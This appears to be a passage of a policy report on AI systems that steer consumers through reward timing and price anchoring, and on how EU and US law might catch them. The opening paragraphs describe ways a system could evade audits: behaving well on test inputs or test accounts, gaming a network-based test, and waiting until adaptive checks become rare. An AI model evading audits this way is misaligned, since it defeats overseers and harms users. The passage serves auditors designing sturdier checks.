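A company that knows how auditors will test its system can train it to pass. Hartline and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning, since a pricing program could also behave well on test inputs and differently on others. This is one reason they prefer to audit data from real use. Test accounts have the same weakness if the system can recognize them.

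A test can limit what an adversary gains even when the adversary passes it. To pass the hidden-reward test across many users, the adversary would have to let people find about 7.5 rewards in 30 presses of the unwanted button. People would then see that this button gives rewards as often as the target, which removes the main benefit of hiding them. The adversary could still control the timing, for example by saving the rewards for the last few rounds, when people have little time left to act on them. Auditors could respond by testing the early and late rounds separately.

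A test based on a fitted network may be easier to evade, because a strategist could fit the same kind of network and train with a penalty for moving the fixed point that auditors watch. Nobody knows how much target share the strategist would lose by doing this.

Auditors can also make their checks harder to predict. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies how an auditor should choose the probability of checking when the agents being audited respond strategically. In its algorithm, the auditor draws these probabilities at random, based on earlier rounds. The algorithm guarantees a limit on how much worse the auditor does, on average per round, than it would with the best fixed probabilities. That limit halves each time the number of rounds quadruples, even if the mix of agents changes from round to round.

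But an auditor who adjusts to past results is also a learner. A patient company could behave well until checks become rare and then start steering, much as the seller in the theorem gave items away before charging full price. A minimum rate of unannounced checks, fixed regardless of past results, would leave the company less to gain from waiting.

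## What the law forbids and requires

An audit that catches a system steering its users can stop it only if some law forbids the steering. Neither the EU nor the United States seems to have a law aimed specifically at planning around what people learn, so regulators have to rely on rules written for other problems. Two invented cases show how well those rules fit:

- A shopping app gives small cash rewards for choosing either of two brands, one of which pays the app a commission. The app hides the other brand's rewards in moments when a user is unlikely to choose it, as the adversary in the button task did. She misses 2 cents a day on average.
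- The shop from the pricing example shows a customer a price of 10 once, then charges her 8 on each of nine visits. She pays €27 more for those nine purchases than she would have at a constant price of 5.

### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

Two bans in the EU's AI Act have applied since February 2025. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, lists four conditions for the first, Article 5(1)(a), and a regulator has to show all of them:

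1. someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system;
2. the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
3. the objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour;
4. this causes them significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition is more precise in the article itself, which the consultancy INNOQ reproduces. The system must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

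The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, as EPR, a network of disability service providers, explains. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but the system must again distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban on manipulative techniques applies even without intent to manipulate. This matters for the app because its developers may have given a program only the goal of raising commission, leaving it to find the hiding on its own. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines take a similar view of systems that learn manipulative techniques in training. But the Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are non-binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act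 authoritatively.

One of the guidelines' examples is similar to the app. It is a game that uses AI to study how individual children behave, then gives them personalised, unpredictable rewards to keep them playing compulsively. A regulator could therefore start from the second ban if the app's users were children. The ban is harder to apply to ordinary adults, because learning from rewards is not a vulnerability due to age, disability or poverty.

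For adults, the main obstacle is the requirement of significant harm. A user who misses out on 2 cents a day loses €7.30 a year, which few people would call significant. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, at least when a system exploits vulnerabilities, so a regulator can probably add up a user's daily losses. It is less certain that the regulator can add up losses across users. A million users would lose €7.3 million a year. The article covers harm to a group of persons, and the guidelines list the scale of the harm as a factor to consider. But a company could argue that many trivial losses don't amount to significant harm, and no court seems to have settled the point.

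The shop has another defence, because every price it shows is real and, under the preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves manipulation. A regulator would have to show that the shop quoted 10 only to change what the customer expected, or at least that the quote had that effect.

The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these bans. No regulator appears to have imposed such a fine for either kind of manipulation so far.

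### Platforms, feeds and unfair selling

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to decide freely. It doesn't require a minimum level of harm. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmark misled users about which accounts X had verified. Anyone could see the checkmark, but no single screenshot can show how rewards are timed. To apply Article 25 to a reward schedule, a regulator would first have to argue that the schedule is part of an interface.

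The article also applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. It doesn't cover a shop that sells only its own goods, and it may not cover the app.

Other articles of the same law require platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of their recommender that doesn't use profiling. Choosing that version should prevent closed-loop steering, but not an open-loop plan.

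The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks to users' wellbeing. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do this, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is looking into similar questions about Snapchat.

Both invented cases fall under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes as a general safety net. Under the directive's general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The test does not require proof of intent or of a minimum loss.

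This is probably the best European rule against the app. The adversary in the button task moved roughly 20% of choices to the promoted option. Similar figures from the app would be strong evidence that it distorted users' choices, even if each choice cost them almost nothing. The regulator would still have to show a lack of diligence, which would be easier if the app had advertised rewards on both brands without mentioning that it hides some of them.

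The directive is less useful against the shop, because traders are generally free to set their own prices as long as they state them correctly. If the shop advertises a discount, a separate EU rule requires it to give the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days as the earlier price. A shop that charged 5 last month can't advertise "10, now 8". But it can quote 10 on one visit and 8 on the next without mentioning a discount, and the customer's expected price will still rise.

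### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a directly applicable regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the recently proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

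The new Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The ban would then cover the shops and apps it currently misses, but it would apply to a reward schedule or a sequence of prices only if a regulator treated these as part of the interface. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

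Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay and engagement streaks. Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch, according to Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026). The invented app might escape this article because it changes which brand people choose, not how long they stay. The article would apply more clearly to a platform that times rewards to keep people scrolling. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal also explicitly counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", so a regulator could challenge steering that takes people's time but not their money.

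The strictest rules on rewards concern games. A leaked draft of the EU's Digital Fairness Act, described in Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026), would ban companies from selling variable rewards to minors. For everyone else, companies would have to show the odds and let players disable loot boxes, which are paid packs with random contents. But average odds wouldn't tell players when rewards will come. In the button task, a notice that each button gives a reward in 25 of 100 rounds would have been true, yet people could still have found that one rewarded them more often than the other.

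Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, a lower threshold than significant harm. It would protect only people the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be minors or vulnerable. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. But the misfortune or circumstance must be serious enough to impair the person's judgment, and a regular customer who has got used to high prices would hardly qualify.

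### The Federal Trade Commission and small losses

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. It has to show that a practice

- causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- leaves them no reasonable way to avoid it;
- brings no benefits to consumers or competition that outweigh the injury.

Intent is not part of the test. Under the agency's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, a point that the AI Act leaves open.

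Orkin, a pest control company, promised customers a fixed annual fee for as long as they renewed, then raised the fee in about 207,000 contracts. The increases brought in over $7 million in a little more than four years, or about $34 per contract. In 1988, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the increases were unfair, even though each customer lost little in any one year.

The app's €7.3 million a year would therefore probably be enough, and its users couldn't easily avoid a loss they had no way of seeing. The shop's customer could have looked elsewhere or refused to pay 8, and unlike Orkin, the shop broke no promise. The FTC might have a better case against the shop under its guides on deceptive pricing, which say a "former price" must be one the seller genuinely offered for a reasonable time. Showing 10 once would not meet that standard, but as in the EU, the rule applies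 only if the shop advertises a discount.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It can order the practice to stop and seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

### State laws on prices and personal data

Since November 2025, New York has required sellers to put a notice next to certain personalised prices. The notice must say, in a prescribed sentence in capital letters, that an algorithm set the price using the customer's personal data. The state can seek up to $1,000 for each violation without proving that anyone paid too much. A retailers' association sued, arguing that the notice violated sellers' freedom of speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025.

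California's law on shared pricing algorithms, in force since January 2026, targets coordination between sellers. It bans using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and pressuring another business into adopting the algorithm's price. Neither invented case involves a second seller. The law would also be hard to apply to the simulated programs that learned to keep prices high, because each ran separately and their owners had agreed on nothing.

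Several states and cities moved to ban surveillance pricing in 2026. New Jersey's governor signed a ban for groceries on 23 July, which ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) calls one of the strongest in the country. The law covers personal data that stores collect online or through sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). It also halts new electronic shelf labels for a year, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026).

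New York's legislature passed a ban on surveillance pricing in June and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul. The bill does not restrict digital price tags, according to *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (Campbell, 2026). In November, New York's city council approved a ban on using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods or services. It was the second such ban by a US city, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. A California bill was still before lawmakers in August.

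These bans would apply to the shop if it used the customer's own history to decide when to show her the price of 10, but not if it steered customers open-loop, taking every new product through the same sequence of prices for everyone.

The table compares the main rules. The last two columns are predictions, because no court has ruled on cases quite like these.

| Rule | Harm a regulator must show | Reward-timing app | Price-training shop |
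|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation ban | Significant | Probably too little per user | Probably too little, and the technique is debatable |
| EU unfair practices directive | None, but choices must be distorted or likely to be | Plausible breach | Lawful unless it misstates a discount |
| FTC unfairness rule | Substantial, including small losses to many people | Plausible breach | Doubtful, since she could refuse the price |
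| New York notice | None | Needed if a reward counts as part of a personalised price | Needed if it uses her data |
| Surveillance pricing bans | None | Unclear | Illegal if it uses her data and sells covered goods |

### Does disclosure change what people do?

A notice is the cheapest remedy for a seller to provide and the easiest for a regulator to check. The closest test of whether notices work is in *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers* (2021), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It reports laboratory experiments in Ireland and Chile in which people shopped with or without notices that prices were personalised. The notices did little to help people recognise personalised prices and had no significant effect on what they bought. Disclosure can even help the strategist, as it helped the extortionate program in the prisoner's dilemma.

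Disclosure seems to work better when it shows people what their repeated choices add up to. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2011) gave customers of a US payday lender different kinds of information about their loans. Showing customers how fees accumulate in dollars with each renewal reduced their borrowing by about 11% over the next four months. A single fee looks small, and percentages and general warnings are more abstract than a dollar total.

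A useful notice in the app might therefore read, "You collected 20 of the 25 rewards on brand A and 5 of the 25 on brand B." Users could then see that both brands offered the same number of rewards. A customer who reads New York's notice learns only that a seller used personal data, not whether the price is high or how it has changed since their first visit.

### Bans and limits on data

A ban doesn't depend on customers reading anything, but lawmakers have to describe the practice in advance. The proposed Digital Fairness Act lists ten forbidden interface tricks, such as fake notifications, and the Commission could extend the list. Hiding rewards from people who are about to look elsewhere would be harder to add, because a regulator can't recognise it without seeing the logs. A ban on any plan that takes account of what customers learn would be far too broad, since it would cover free trials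 and spreading good lectures over a term.

Limits on data could make steering less precise. People in the EU can already object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop profiling them for that purpose. For customers who object, this would block the kind of marketing models that the betting company used.

A law's effect depends heavily on which data it restricts. Article 12 of the proposed Act would bar advertisers from profiling based on sensitive categories such as health or religion. Binz and colleagues' tests with personal details suggest that a learner model hardly needs these. The valuable data are people's choices, many of which a shop must record to deliver orders and handle returns. A law could let the shop keep purchase records for these purposes but forbid using them to set prices, which is roughly how the surveillance pricing bans work.

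Even then, the company could train a model on other people's records and use a fixed plan. If real customers behaved like the learners in Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, removing individual data would reduce the steering by less than a third.

### The case against stricter rules

Bans on personalised prices can take discounts away from people who need them. A pharmacy that sends discount codes only to occasional customers, for example, might respond to a ban by sending none. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) used pricing experiments at a recruitment website and estimated that over 60% of customers would pay less under personalised prices than under the most profitable single price.

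But the same study found that customers as a group would be worse off with personalised prices, because those who paid more would lose more than the others would gain. These customers were businesses looking for staff, so the balance could differ for people buying groceries. The study also covers only what customers are willing to pay now, not what a seller can teach them to pay. A law that targeted only this teaching could leave ordinary discounts alone, but regulators would find a breach much harder to prove.

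People also like personalised services. The Commission considered requiring companies to switch off attention-maximising features by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, replies that people can enjoy a service without wanting the company to keep testing how to hold their attention. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. This is weak evidence about the public as a whole, because it excludes people who opposed action or didn't respond.

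Businesses warn that tighter rules would be costly. The head of the games company Supercell said in 2025 that tighter rules on in-game currencies could deal a "critical blow" to European games companies, according to Mobilegamer.biz. Briefly's *What do Europeans have to say about the Digital Fairness Act?* relays a similar argument, that the Act would effectively ban personalised advertising and make it more expensive for small firms to reach customers. But the advertising ban in the published proposal covers only minors and sensitive data.

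Sceptics say the Act could duplicate existing law instead of improving enforcement, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The 2005 directive could already apply to the invented app, which gives their view some support. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often covers deceptive design, but argues that making regulators prove unfairness case by case has not stopped such design from spreading.

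Her article also cites the Commission's estimate that the proposal would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU, too little for most people to complain or sue over. A customer who loses €7.30 a year to an app has even less reason to do either, so enforcing rules against this kind of steering will depend on regulators who can obtain the logs that show these small losses and add them up.
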